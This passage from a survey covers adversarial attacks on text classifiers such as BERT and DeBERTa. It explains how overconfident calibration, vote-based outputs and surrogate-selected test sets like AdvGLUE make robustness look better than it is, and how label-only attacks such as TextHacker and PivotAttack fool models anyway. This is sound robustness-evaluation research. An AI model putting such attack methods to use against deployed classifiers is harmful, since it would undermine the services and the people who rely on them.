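| Original | 2.0 | 0.881 | 1.000 |
| With A | 1.8 | 0.858 | 1.000 |
| With B | 1.2 | 0.769 | 1.000 |
| With B and C | −0.3 | 0.426 | 0.002 |

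At T = 1 the attack keeps B, moves to the next word, finds C and flips the label. At T = 0.05 the confidences in the first three rows are within one ten-billionth of 1, and most classifiers use 32-bit numbers, which round all three to exactly 1. A typical attack skips a word when no candidate lowers the score, as Li, Xu and colleagues explain, so it would never reach the text with B and C, which the model still misclassifies.

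With unlimited decimal places, B would still rank above A, so in two-label tasks rounding is probably the main reason the scores hide weaknesses from the attack. A very high temperature has a similar effect because it pushes every confidence towards 50%.

### Higher accuracy with the same predictions

Raina, Tan and colleagues measured how much this can change a robustness figure in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024). They fine-tuned the base versions of DeBERTa, RoBERTa and BERT with three random seeds each, then attacked them with TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and DeepWordBug at TextAttack's default settings. For this experiment they used Rotten Tomatoes (also called MR), AG News, and a dataset of tweets in six emotion categories.

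On Rotten Tomatoes, lowering DeBERTa's temperature raised its accuracy from 17.8% to 54.4% under TextFooler and from 20.1% to 65.6% under DeepWordBug. Its clean accuracy stayed at 89.0% because no prediction changed. BERT's accuracy rose from 21.0% to 45.8% under TextFooler and from 23.1% to 57.5% under DeepWordBug. Every altered text that fooled the original BERT still fools the rescaled one, so its true robustness is no higher than 21.0%.

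The size of the effect depends on the data and the attack. For DeBERTa on AG News, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 31.6% to 84.8%. That is well above the result for any of the eleven defences in the benchmark by Li, Xu and colleagues, although the model and attack limits differed. On the tweets, accuracy rose only from 5.8% to 16.6%. Accuracy under BAE also rose less, from 31.4% to 37.7% on Rotten Tomatoes. One possible reason is that BAE often succeeds with a single replacement, and an attack doesn't need the scores to guide it when one replacement flips the label.

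Raina and colleagues also compared how TextFooler and PWWS rank the words of a text for the ordinary DeBERTa and for the overconfident copy. Each attack should rank the words the same way for both, because the classifier is the same, but the average correlation between the two rankings was only 0.29 for TextFooler and 0.28 for PWWS (1 would mean identical rankings).

### Overconfidence by accident

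This result can occur without anyone deliberately changing the temperature. Raina and colleagues came across it while adapting Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), an adversarial training method from image recognition, to text. The DDi-trained models were almost 100% confident in nearly every prediction because of one step in the method, gradient normalisation.

A gradient determines the direction and size of each training update. Normalisation rescales every gradient to the same length, while the more common gradient clipping shortens only those above a limit. DeBERTa's average confidence on clean texts was 97.1% with ordinary training, 97.0% with clipping and 99.96% with normalisation. Gradients usually shrink as a model fits its training data, so normalisation probably keeps pushing the logits apart after the model has learned the labels.

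To test whether the extra robustness was real, Raina and colleagues recalibrated the models. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. The attacker finds the temperature that best fits a set of labelled texts, attacks a copy of the model with that temperature, and submits the resulting texts to the original model. The table shows DeBERTa's accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes. PGD is the adversarial training method from the previous section.

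| Model | TextFooler (%) | TextFooler, recalibrated (%) | DeepWordBug (%) | DeepWordBug, recalibrated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.8 | 17.8 | 20.1 | 20.1 |
| Low temperature (overconfident) | 54.4 | 17.8 | 65.6 | 21.6 |
| High temperature (underconfident) | 21.0 | 21.9 | 32.2 | 31.5 |
| Ordinary, normalised gradients | 47.2 | 18.8 | 59.1 | 21.1 |
| DDi | 56.5 | 18.4 | 66.7 | 22.9 |
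| PGD | 19.9 | 19.9 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| PGD, normalised gradients | 58.0 | 17.7 | 67.0 | 25.7 |

Recalibration removes almost all of the gain from every overconfident model. Adding normalisation to PGD appears to improve results under TextFooler by 38 points before recalibration, but makes them two points worse afterwards. Ordinary PGD keeps its small gains, so recalibration does not make every defence look bad.

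### A gain that survives recalibration

Raina and colleagues regard one related method as a real improvement: training the model at a high temperature and using the normal one afterwards. Dividing the logits by 200 in training brings the confidences closer together, and the model compensates by learning logits that are further apart. An attack may then have to change the text more to reverse their order.

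Most of the apparent benefit is still an artefact. On Rotten Tomatoes, DeBERTa trained this way scored 56.6% under TextFooler before recalibration and 26.8% after it. The fair baseline is the recalibrated model with normalised gradients and an ordinary training temperature, which scored 18.8%, so the gain was eight points. Under DeepWordBug the gain was 14 points, and clean accuracy fell by one point. For BERT, a training temperature of 100 raised accuracy after recalibration from 21.0% to 27.1% under TextFooler and from 23.1% to 28.9% under DeepWordBug.

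On AG News, the method's effect differed with the amount of training data. With the full training set, a temperature of 20 lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 29.5% to 23.5%. With only 10,000 training examples, the same temperature raised it from 32.3% to 38.3%. Raina and colleagues don't explain the difference. The gains on Rotten Tomatoes are plausible but modest, and a developer can't assume they will carry over to another dataset.

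### Counting votes instead of averaging scores

SAFER and RanMASK classify many random variants of each text. The system can average the variants' logits, or count how many variants predict each label and report the vote shares as its confidence. Li, Xu and colleagues compared the two on AG News. (RanMASK-5% hides 5% of the words and RanMASK-90% hides 90%.)

| Defence on BERT | Averaged logits: accuracy under TextFooler (%) | Votes: accuracy under TextFooler (%) |
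|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8 | 78.6 |
| RanMASK-5% | 21.5 | 68.6 |
| RanMASK-90% | 37.9 | 47.9 |

Suppose that a replacement lowers the model's confidence on all 100 variants from 0.95 to 0.70. The average drops by 25 points, which the attack can detect, but the vote remains 100 to 0. This happens most easily when the variants are nearly alike. With 90% of the words hidden, the variants differ so much that the model often predicts different labels for them, and the vote shares change before the overall prediction does. That probably explains why voting adds 47 points for SAFER and RanMASK-5% but only ten for RanMASK-90%.

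*Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) reports a similar effect for a defence that adds random noise inside the network and masks words in the input. On AG News, voting raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler by 22 points, to 85.4%. The paper calls voting a practical defence against attacks that need confidence scores, but averages logits in its main comparison for fairness.

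Li, Xu and colleagues take much the same position. They expect voting to help in practice but recommend averaged logits for showing that a new defence works. There is a good case for reporting the voting result too, because an attacker who sees only vote shares has less information to work with, SAFER's mathematical guarantee applies to the voting version, and a developer might well deploy that version.

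But a developer could create the same obstacle for attacks on an undefended BERT by returning only the predicted label. Comparing a voting SAFER with a BERT that reveals its exact confidence therefore counts the benefit of hiding the scores as part of SAFER's robustness. The 78.6% would be easier to interpret beside the accuracy of an undefended BERT under an attack that also has access only to labels.

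### Attacks that need only the label

Such attacks exist and work well against undefended models. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) introduced one that first replaces random words with neighbours among the counter-fitted embeddings until the label flips, changing up to 30% of the text. It then restores original words for as long as the label stays wrong. Finally, a genetic search looks for combinations with higher USE similarity to the original, accepting only texts that the model still misclassifies.

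On the same 1,000 AG News texts that Jin and colleagues used, the label-only attack reduced BERT's accuracy to 5.8%, compared with 12.5% under TextFooler, and changed 12.2% of the words rather than 22.0%. It was slightly weaker on SNLI, leaving accuracy at 5.2% rather than 4.0%. The two attacks followed different rules, since the label-only attack maximises similarity without requiring a minimum, but withholding confidence scores did not protect BERT.

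One might expect label-only attacks to need far more queries than TextFooler. Guo and colleagues gave both the same small query budgets against BERT. The five label-only attacks have the same success rate because they share the starting step that determines whether they succeed. They differ only in how well they clean up the text afterwards. The last column is for LBA, the newest of the five.

| Dataset (query limit) | Success: TextFooler (%) | Success: label-only (%) | Words changed: TextFooler (%) | Words changed: LBA (%) |
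|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (50) | 13.7 | 90.7 | 11.4 | 14.0 |
| MR (150) | 73.2 | 94.6 | 14.9 | 12.1 |
| AG News (100) | 16.1 | 78.0 | 6.3 | 14.3 |
| AG News (300) | 55.9 | 87.7 | 14.4 | 12.7 |

TextFooler uses about 43 queries to rank the words of an average news item before it tries any replacement. Random replacement flips the label sooner but damages the text. With 100 queries, an older label-only attack still changed 39% of the words on AG News. So at small query budgets, a label-only attacker mainly loses text quality. If a study rejects heavily altered texts, the success rate falls too. *TextHacker* (2022) allowed only four synonyms per word and discarded results with 25% or more of the words changed. With up to 2,000 queries, its label-only attack succeeded on 63.2% of AG News texts, and the attack by Maheshwary and colleagues succeeded on 54.7%. Both did better than two population-based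 attacks that used BERT's confidence scores (40.5% and 45.8%).

An attacker who collects enough labels can use them in place of confidence scores. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) keeps a small set of words fixed, randomly alters the rest of the text many times, and counts how often the label stays the same. In a phrase from MR, "shaping one great character interaction throughline", fixing "great" and "character" was enough to keep the prediction stable, so the attack targets those two words. The count provides a graded signal from labels alone, and the choice of temperature doesn't affect it.

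A small test suggests that this matters outside the laboratory. The TextHacker attack fooled Amazon's commercial sentiment service on 15 of 20 IMDB reviews, using only the labels it returned. With so few reviews, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. But these results come almost entirely from undefended models, and they do not show how far a label-only attack would reduce SAFER's 78.6%.

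### Warning signs from image classification

Researchers had already found the same problem in image classifiers. Attacks on these models usually follow the gradient of the model's error, and some defences make that gradient useless even though adversarial images that fool the model still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* distinguishes gradients that are missing or wrong, gradients that vary with random choices in the defence, and gradients that become too small or too large to use. The paper finds that seven of the nine defences it examined from a leading 2018 conference relied on these effects. Its new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

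TextFooler uses no gradients, but the change in confidence after each edit serves the same purpose. Several of the paper's warning signs therefore apply to text as well:

- an attack with less information about the model does better than one with more;
- random changes succeed where a guided search fails;
- a larger perturbation budget does not raise the success rate;
- an attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some inputs.

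A fifth sign is that a one-step gradient attack does better than a repeated one. None of the signs is conclusive. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, even though some defences hide their gradients without showing these signs.

### Checks an evaluator can run

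The quickest check is to recalibrate the model and repeat the attack. This can miss underconfident models, as the table of DeBERTa results shows. Raina and colleagues therefore also searched for the temperature that gives the lowest after-attack accuracy, using DeepWordBug on separate validation texts. For the underconfident DeBERTa, the temperature they found lowered accuracy from 21.0% to 17.8% under TextFooler and from 32.2% to 22.0% under DeepWordBug. The search is slow because every temperature needs another attack run.

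A poor adjustment can make the masking worse. When Raina and colleagues tried Platt scaling, a more flexible form of calibration, the same underconfident model's accuracy under TextFooler rose to 70.3%. The evaluator should therefore keep the lowest accuracy found across several settings, including the original one.

These checks need the logits, which the evaluator has but an outside attacker may not. With two labels, an attacker can recover the rescaled gap as log(P / (1 − P)), but only if the service returns enough decimal places. If it returns 1.000 for every text, the attacker can't recover the gap.

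If the defence takes a vote, the evaluator should also attack a version that averages the logits, and report both results. A label-only attack is useful for any model, because temperature has no effect on it. The ordinary DeBERTa and its rescaled copies would return the same label for every query and so receive the same score. For a fair comparison with TextFooler, the label-only attack needs the same constraints, especially the same minimum similarity.

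The evaluator can also attack an undefended model and test the defended one on the resulting texts. This immediately exposes the masking if the defense only rescales scores, but it is less reliable for a separately trained model. Texts that PWWS made against the ordinary DeBERTa reduced the DDi-trained model's accuracy to 50.0%, while attacking that model directly reduced it only to 61.1%. A direct attack that does worse than transferred texts is probably not working properly. The transferred texts still revealed only part of the weakness, since the direct attack reduced accuracy to 23.1% after recalibration. High accuracy on transferred texts does not show that a model is robust, as the earlier tests on stored adversarial texts showed.

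## Fixed adversarial test sets

A stored collection of adversarial texts avoids the problem of uninformative confidence scores because no program searches the tested model for weaknesses. The model labels each text once, and its score is the share it gets right. Every model is tested on the same texts, and people can check them beforehand and remove the bad ones. Testing also takes less computation. The best-known collection, AdvGLUE, needs about 5,000 predictions, while running TextFooler on all of AG News takes millions of queries. However, the texts were found by attacking other models, called surrogates, and are not adapted to the model being tested.

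The choice of surrogate can decide which model looks better. Wang, Wang and colleagues (*InfoBERT*, 2020) ran TextFooler against BERT-large and RoBERTa-large on 1,000 SNLI sentence pairs, stored the altered texts, and tested several models on both sets. Their defence, InfoBERT, adds two terms to the training objective. One penalises keeping more information about each word than the label requires, and the other ties the vector for the whole sentence to words that are informative but not easy to exploit. The table shows accuracy on the stored texts.

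| Model | Texts found against BERT (%) | Texts found against RoBERTa (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.0 | 44.9 |
| BERT with InfoBERT | 36.7 | 45.4 |
| BERT with FreeLB | 46.6 | 50.5 |
| RoBERTa | 56.6 | 19.4 |
| RoBERTa with InfoBERT | 59.8 | 42.5 |
| RoBERTa with FreeLB | 60.4 | 41.2 |

RoBERTa looks far more robust than BERT in the first column and far less robust in the second. InfoBERT raises BERT's accuracy by 37 points on the adversarial texts found by attacking BERT, but by only half a point on the others. Much of the 37-point gain probably comes from retraining alone. In tests by Mein and colleagues, retraining BERT without any defense was enough to make it resist many stored adversarial texts.

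### Building AdvGLUE

GLUE is a collection of English language tasks for comparing models. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) contains adversarial versions of five of them: SST-2 (sentiment), MNLI and RTE (entailment), QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) and QQP (whether two questions mean the same thing).

1. They took texts from GLUE's public development sets: 1,000 each for the larger tasks, and all of them for SST-2 and RTE.
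2. They attacked three surrogates: a BERT model, a RoBERTa model and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. Five attacks changed words: TextFooler, TextBugger, BERT-Attack, the particle-swarm attack and CompAttack, a white-box attack that combines the other four kinds of change. Three more attacks rewrote whole sentences.
3. They kept a text only if it also fooled the other two surrogates.
4. They removed texts from the word-level attacks if more than 15% of the words had changed. For rewritten sentences, they kept those with the highest automatic similarity scores.
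5. Five crowd workers labelled each remaining text. A text stayed only if at least four of them chose the same label and it matched the original.
6. They added texts that they considered valid without this review. Some had distracting additions, such as a random web address or the words "and true is true". Others came from earlier human-made test sets.

AdvGLUE has a hidden test set of 4,978 texts and a public development set of 738. Developers upload a model to a server, which returns the model's scores. About half of the test texts come from word-level attacks, a third from sentence-level changes and 15% from the human-made sets. Only 431 texts come from TextFooler, so an AdvGLUE score measures much more than resistance to TextFooler.

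A typical surviving text is a review that says "the primitive force of this film seems to bubble up", with "bubble" misspelled as "bybble". The misspelling changed all three surrogates' predictions from positive to negative.

### What the filters removed

TextFooler succeeded on 95.4% of SST-2 texts before this curation and on 9.0% after it. After curation, every attack had a success rate below 11% on every task. Wang, Xu and colleagues summarise this by saying that around 90% of the adversarial examples change the original meaning or mislead human annotators. Readers can easily take this to mean that people rejected nine texts in ten. Cao, Sun and colleagues (2024) repeat the figure in that sense in *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts*.

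The detailed results in *Adversarial GLUE* are different. The table gives the share of successful attacks removed at each stage, averaged over the five word-level attacks except in the first two rows.

| Task and attack | Did not fool all surrogates (%) | Too many words changed (%) | Annotators disagreed (%) | Annotators agreed on a new label (%) | Kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, TextFooler | 63.6 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 5.4 | 9.4 |
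| SST-2, TextBugger | 64.9 | 22.4 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 10.0 |
| SST-2, all five | 61.5 | 16.0 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 10.4 |
| MNLI, all five | 41.4 | 39.4 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| RTE, all five | 56.0 | 21.4 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| QNLI, all five | 63.6 | 18.6 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| QQP, all five | 50.7 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 4.9 |

The two automatic filters removed about 75% of TextFooler's successful attacks on SST-2, and human review then removed another 16%. Across the five tasks, human review removed only 10% to 14% of successful attacks. Most of the removed texts failed the transfer filter, which does not check meaning, so it also rejects good paraphrases that fool BERT but not RoBERTa.

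A fairer measure of validity is the share of texts people rejected out of those they read. This share was 63% for TextFooler on SST-2 and ranged from 53% to 71% across the five tasks. It was only 22% for TextBugger on SST-2, probably because readers can still understand misspelled words.

Even these figures don't measure the share of all successful attacks that are invalid, because the automatic filters had already removed some texts. The 15% cap removed the most heavily altered texts, which probably raised the share of valid ones. The transfer filter may have lowered it. If an altered review really has become negative, every good model will label it negative, so it counts as fooling all three surrogates and passes the filter. This could help explain why people rejected so many of TextFooler's texts here, whereas participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study gave 86% of its altered reviews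 their original label.

The agreement rule is also strict. The qualified workers were right about 89.2% of unaltered SST-2 texts and 80.4% of unaltered MNLI pairs. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least four out of five gave the correct label would be

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p)

where p is the accuracy of one worker. That comes to about 91% for SST-2 and 75% for MNLI, so the rule would reject about a quarter of MNLI pairs that nobody had altered. The rule suits a test set, since it leaves few doubtful labels, but a rejected text isn't necessarily an invalid one.

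### Why BERT scores below chance

BERT-large averages 33.7 across the five AdvGLUE tasks, compared with 85.8 on the ordinary GLUE development sets. It does worse than random guessing on every AdvGLUE task. On SST-2, for example, its accuracy is 33.0%, while guessing would give about 50%.

This follows partly from how Wang, Xu and colleagues chose the texts. Their transfer filter kept only texts that the surrogates got wrong. With two labels, a new model that always agreed with the surrogates would score 0%, and one whose answers had no relation to theirs would score about 50%. A model that shared some of their weaknesses would score in between. The BERT-large in the test had different random seeds from the surrogate but the same kind of pretraining, so one would expect it to score below 50%.

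This selection also makes an AdvGLUE score different from after-attack accuracy. After-attack accuracy includes the texts on which the model withstood a direct attack, but AdvGLUE leaves out those on which the surrogate models withstood the attack. On QQP, TextFooler's success rate after curation was 1.7%, so more than 98% of its attempted attacks added nothing to the set. BERT's 37.9% accuracy on the QQP part was therefore measured on a small group of unusually difficult questions.

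The transfer filter may not fully explain BERT's low scores, because BERT does even worse on the human-made texts, which did not go through the curation. It scores between 32% and 46% on the five kinds of word-level attack, but 16.3% on texts from CheckList and 10.5% on those from AdvSQuAD, a set with distracting sentences. AdvSQuAD contributes only 57 texts, all with the same correct label, so a model that leans towards the other label gets nearly all of them wrong. The human-made examples that Wang, Xu and colleagues print also fooled all three surrogates, so the human-made texts may have been selected to some extent too.

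Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested the effect of such selection on four datasets, including MNLI and SNLI, without altering any texts. For each of 18 pretrained models, they removed the examples that simple classifiers could label correctly using that model's internal vectors, then tested all 18 models on the remaining examples.

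The examples that remained after filtering were harder for nearly every model. When the strongest model was used for filtering, no model scored above 45% on MNLI, where most had previously scored between 80% and 90%. But the ranking of the models changed with the model used for filtering. A model usually fell several places, and never rose, when the examples had been filtered with its own pretrained version. Stronger filtering models also left more examples on which the original annotators had disagreed. Phang and colleagues therefore advise against measuring a dataset's difficulty with the model used to build it.

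AdvGLUE's human review deals with the disagreement problem, but it can't remove the bias against BERT and RoBERTa. Wang, Xu and colleagues respond that ELECTRA, which they didn't use as a surrogate, scored 41.7, below RoBERTa's 50.2. This shows that the texts can fool other encoders. However, ELECTRA matched or beat RoBERTa on three of the five tasks, and its low average comes from MNLI and RTE, where it scored 17% and 23%. The other three encoders that had no part in the selection (ALBERT, DeBERTa and T5, which also generates text) all scored above both BERT and RoBERTa. They may be more robust, but the selection would favour them even if they weren't.

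### Defences that lose their advantage

In the tests by Li, Xu and colleagues, FreeLB and InfoBERT both clearly improved BERT's accuracy under direct attack. But on AdvGLUE, InfoBERT scores lower than undefended RoBERTa, and FreeLB scores almost the same as it. For MNLI and QQP, each AdvGLUE figure below is the average of the two scores reported for that task.

| Test | No defence (%) | FreeLB (%) | InfoBERT (%) |
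|---|---|---|---|
| Direct TextFooler attack on BERT, AG News | 19.1 | 31.6 | 31.8 |
| Direct TextFooler attack on BERT, IMDB | 10.3 | 29.4 | 19.2 |
| AdvGLUE with RoBERTa-large, average | 50.2 | 50.5 | 46.0 |
| AdvGLUE, texts from TextFooler only | 56.5 | 52.0 | 55.5 |
| AdvGLUE, SST-2 | 58.5 | 61.7 | 47.6 |
| AdvGLUE, MNLI | 45.2 | 29.6 | 45.8 |
| AdvGLUE, RTE | 45.4 | 62.2 | 39.5 |
| AdvGLUE, QNLI | 52.5 | 62.3 | 54.9 |
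| AdvGLUE, QQP | 49.5 | 36.6 | 42.4 |

FreeLB ties on average because its gains and losses cancel out. For example, it gains 17 points on RTE but loses 16 on MNLI. By type of text, its largest gains are on CheckList and AdvSQuAD, at about 29 points each, but it does worse than plain RoBERTa on four of the five word-level attacks. Neither defence helps on the TextFooler texts, which are the closest match to the direct test.

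The two tests used different base models, which could matter a great deal. SMART, another training method that perturbs embeddings, raised RoBERTa's AdvGLUE score by 3.5 points but lowered BERT's by 3.4. So FreeLB and InfoBERT might have done better on AdvGLUE if applied to BERT. The base model probably doesn't fully explain InfoBERT's result, though, because InfoBERT also improved RoBERTa-large on the stored SNLI texts in its original paper.

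A poor training run may account for part of InfoBERT's result. On unaltered RTE texts, the model scored 74.0%, compared with 86.6% for plain RoBERTa. It scored this low even though *InfoBERT* and *Adversarial GLUE* share several authors, including the first author, and *Adversarial GLUE* reports the best results from several settings.

There is also a more basic reason to expect direct attacks and fixed test sets to disagree, which is that they measure different things. A defence can make a direct attack harder by forcing it to make more changes, even when the model still has weaknesses. In a stored text the changes have already been made, so the test measures only whether the model makes the same mistake as the surrogates. A defence could therefore do well on one test and badly on the other without either result being wrong. Running both tests on the same trained models would show how often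 this happens.

### What ANLI, CheckList and AdvGLUE++ measure

Other fixed test sets are based on different definitions of robustness. ANLI (Adversarial NLI; Yixin Nie and colleagues, 2020) contains entailment problems that people wrote while trying to fool a model. One premise describes a Slovakian fashion model who appeared on the cover of *Vogue Italia*, and the hypothesis is that she lives in Italy. The correct answer is "neutral" because the premise doesn't establish where she lives. The problems have no original versions to compare them with, so ANLI measures accuracy on difficult reasoning problems and can't show whether a small change to a text flips a prediction.

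ANLI also has a strong surrogate effect. Its writers tried to fool BERT-large in the first round and RoBERTa-large in the second and third. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained both models only on SNLI and MNLI, then tested them on ANLI. BERT scored 21.8% and RoBERTa 49.2% on the first round, but BERT scored 28.8% and RoBERTa 24.8% on the third. Guessing would give about 33%. Adding ANLI's own training examples and another entailment dataset raised BERT's overall score from 26.5% to 49.3%, so two ANLI scores are comparable only if the models had the same training data.

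CheckList (Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues, 2020) uses templates to test particular abilities, such as handling negation or the order of events. One such test sentence, included in AdvGLUE, is "I think this movie is perfect, but I used to think it was annoying". A model that labels it negative has failed to identify which opinion is current. A CheckList failure is easier to interpret than a TextFooler success, because the template shows what the model got wrong. But the templates cover only abilities chosen in advance, and CheckList does not search for wording that would make a particular model fail.

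AdvGLUE++ is closer to ordinary attacks. *DecodingTrust* (2023), a study of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, introduced it because the original AdvGLUE texts came from attacks on older encoders. The new texts come from five word-level attacks on Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna, chat models derived from Meta's LLaMA. GPT-4's average accuracy fell from 78.2% on AdvGLUE to 55.6% on the texts produced by attacking Alpaca, and GPT-3.5's fell from 67.4% to 49.2%.

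Part of that fall may come from bad labels. The description of how AdvGLUE++ was made mentions no human review like the one for AdvGLUE. GPT-4's accuracy on QQP fell from 92.2% to 23.1%, far below chance, although GPT-4 was not a surrogate. Changing one word can easily make two equivalent questions different, in which case GPT-4 would be right and the stored label wrong. On SST-2, its accuracy rose from 69.9% to 77.2%. The average therefore obscures very different results, and people need to check the QQP texts in particular before errors on them are treated as model failures.

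### Current use, ageing and leakage

Researchers still use these sets, mostly for large language models. Two surveys, *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025) and *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025), list AdvGLUE among the main robustness benchmarks. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) uses ANLI accuracy as a measure of adversarial robustness in language models that have had some of their layers removed.

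*Decomposed Trust* (Asante, Chowdhury and Li, 2025) tests compressed versions of Llama-2 and Qwen-2.5 on AdvGLUE++ and concludes that compression generally improves adversarial robustness. It measures robustness as the drop in accuracy from clean to adversarial texts, which can be misleading when clean accuracy also changes. For example, if compression lowered a model's clean accuracy from 90% to 70% and its adversarial accuracy from 60% to 50%, the drop would shrink from 30 points to 20, and the model would count as more robust despite making more errors on both kinds of text. Both accuracies are needed to rule this out. Attacking the compressed models directly would also show whether they had become harder to fool or only shared fewer weaknesses with the surrogate models used to build AdvGLUE++.

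Old adversarial texts become less effective as models change. In the *DecodingTrust* tests, AdvGLUE's word-level texts fooled GPT-4 only about 20% of the time, although they had fooled every surrogate model. GPT-4 scored 78.2%, more than 12 points above the best fine-tuned model on the AdvGLUE leaderboard. That is progress on these texts, but the lower scores on AdvGLUE++ are a reason not to treat it as general resistance to word changes. *Robustness Over Time* (2023) reuses AdvGLUE texts to compare successive versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A fixed set suits this comparison because any change in the score must come from the model or the way it is prompted.

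Cao and colleagues propose rebuilding the test set whenever a new model, dataset or attack appears. Their system attacks an earlier model, filters the results automatically, and has people review what remains. They used it to make the first such benchmark for Tibetan, with texts found by attacking a Tibetan BERT, and tested three sizes of another model, CINO, which scored between 55.7% and 57.3%. Regular rebuilding would keep the texts difficult, but scores from different editions wouldn't be comparable unless someone tested the old models again. The method also favors the newer model, since the texts are selected for fooling its predecessor.

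Unlike unfair selection, leakage makes a model look too good. AdvGLUE's test set is hidden, but its development set is public, and so are the GLUE texts and labels from which most of its test texts derive. The texts taken from ANLI and AdvSQuAD are also available elsewhere. A model that has memorised an original review and its label might recognise a version with one changed word. None of these studies measures how much leakage has raised scores. The original BERT finished pretraining before AdvGLUE existed, so it could have been trained on AdvGLUE's altered texts only during fine-tuning. Newer encoders such as ModernBERT may have been pretrained on some of them, which could give them an advantage over BERT unrelated to robustness.

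## What a shared benchmarking standard would have to specify

A fixed test set shows only whether a model shares the weaknesses of older models. To compare how well models withstand attacks aimed at them, laboratories need to run the same attack on each model in the same way. Several groups have built parts of such a standard for text, and image classification has had a working one since 2020.

### Existing toolkits and protocols

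Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, introduced the library behind many of the comparisons so far. They wanted to make attacks comparable after years in which each came with its own code, test sample and victim model. They also ran several attacks in the new library and printed the success rates beside those from the original papers. These are some of their results for BERT:

| Attack and dataset | Original paper (%) | TextAttack (%) |
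|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, AG News | 86.7 | 79.5 |
| TextFooler, MR | 86.7 | 88.7 |
| TextFooler, IMDB | 85.0 | 100.0 (100 reviews) |
| BAE, MR | 48.3 | 61.5 |
| Particle swarm, SST-2 | 91.2 | 91.3 |
| Particle swarm, SNLI | 78.9 | 91.8 |

The rates differ by up to 15 points in both directions. Some of the causes lie in the attack, as with particle swarm, where the library merged three lists of HowNet synonyms into one and so gave the attack more words to try. The victim models also differed, because Morris and colleagues attacked the ones supplied with the library. Their 79.5% for TextFooler on AG News is almost the same as the 79.6% in the benchmark by Li, Xu and colleagues, although only the benchmark caps the share of changed words at 30%. So the cap may have had little effect, and the choice of victim model could explain the low figure.

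Users of the library still choose the settings, the model and the texts, and the defaults can change between versions. The 2020 paper lists TextBugger's similarity limit as an angular similarity of 0.8, while later documentation gives a cosine of 0.8. These two limits are less than one degree apart, but the cut in BERT-Attack's default number of candidates from 48 to 8 matters more.

OpenAttack is the main alternative to TextAttack. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) counts 15 attacks in OpenAttack and notes that it also supports Chinese. According to *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), it covers more types of attack than TextAttack, including attacks on whole sentences. The two libraries can give different results for the same attack, as the 22-point gap for TextBugger on IMDB in the TCAB collection suggested. Asthana and colleagues found that OpenAttack's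 version of TextBugger had a success rate nine points higher on Wikipedia comments but three points lower on SST-2.

Two other toolkits cover more kinds of test. *Robustness Gym* (2021) combines attacks with tests on subgroups of the data, on automatically transformed texts and on stored evaluation sets. In a trial with a team that builds sentiment models, it revealed drops in performance of 18% or more. *TextFlint* (2021) offers a similar mix and produces a report on the results. Both make it easy to run many tests, but two laboratories using the same toolkit could still choose different tests.

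TextDefender, the code that Li, Xu and colleagues released with their benchmark, goes further because it sets the same perturbation budget for every defence. But it covers only AG News and IMDB, and it reports results for each of its three attacks separately, so a reader can't tell how many texts survive all three.

*From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) proposes a fuller protocol. Its toolkit, RobTest, makes eight kinds of change to the input text: typos, look-alike characters, sound-alike spellings, synonyms, other words that fit the context, different inflections, different sentence structures, and irrelevant additions. The paper labels each kind as typical of ordinary users, of attackers, or of both. RobTest applies each kind at several strengths and scores the model separately on each kind. The paper demonstrates RobTest on RoBERTa,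 so it provides no reference figures for BERT.

BODEGA, a framework for testing attacks on misinformation classifiers, provides standard datasets and a standard score. Fazla and colleagues describe the score as having three parts, each between 0 and 1, which measure whether the prediction changed, how similar the meaning is according to a trained scoring model, and how similar the characters are. The published averages are consistent with multiplying the three. Against BERT on rumour detection, BERT-Attack succeeded on 44% of the texts and DeepWordBug on 23%, but their scores were close (0.18 and 0.16) because DeepWordBug's altered texts were more similar to the originals. The combined score can rank attacks, but a developer who wants to know how often the classifier fails needs the separate parts.

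### How image classification got a comparable number

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with the same settings for every model. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. A third searches for the smallest change that flips the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and uses only the model's scores. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

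Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from published papers on defences. For all but one model, they found a lower accuracy than the paper had reported, by more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. One defence had a reported accuracy of 52.4% under attack. Its accuracy under each of AutoAttack's four attacks was 40.0%, 32.3%, 79.3% and 20.4%, an average of 43.0%. Under the worst-case rule, which counts an image as an error if at least one attack breaks it, its accuracy was 18.5%.

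*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) turned AutoAttack into a public leaderboard and fixed the perturbation size for each dataset. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, an attack may change each colour value by at most 8/255 of its range, or about 3%. Earlier papers had settled on sizes small enough that the correct label should stay the same.

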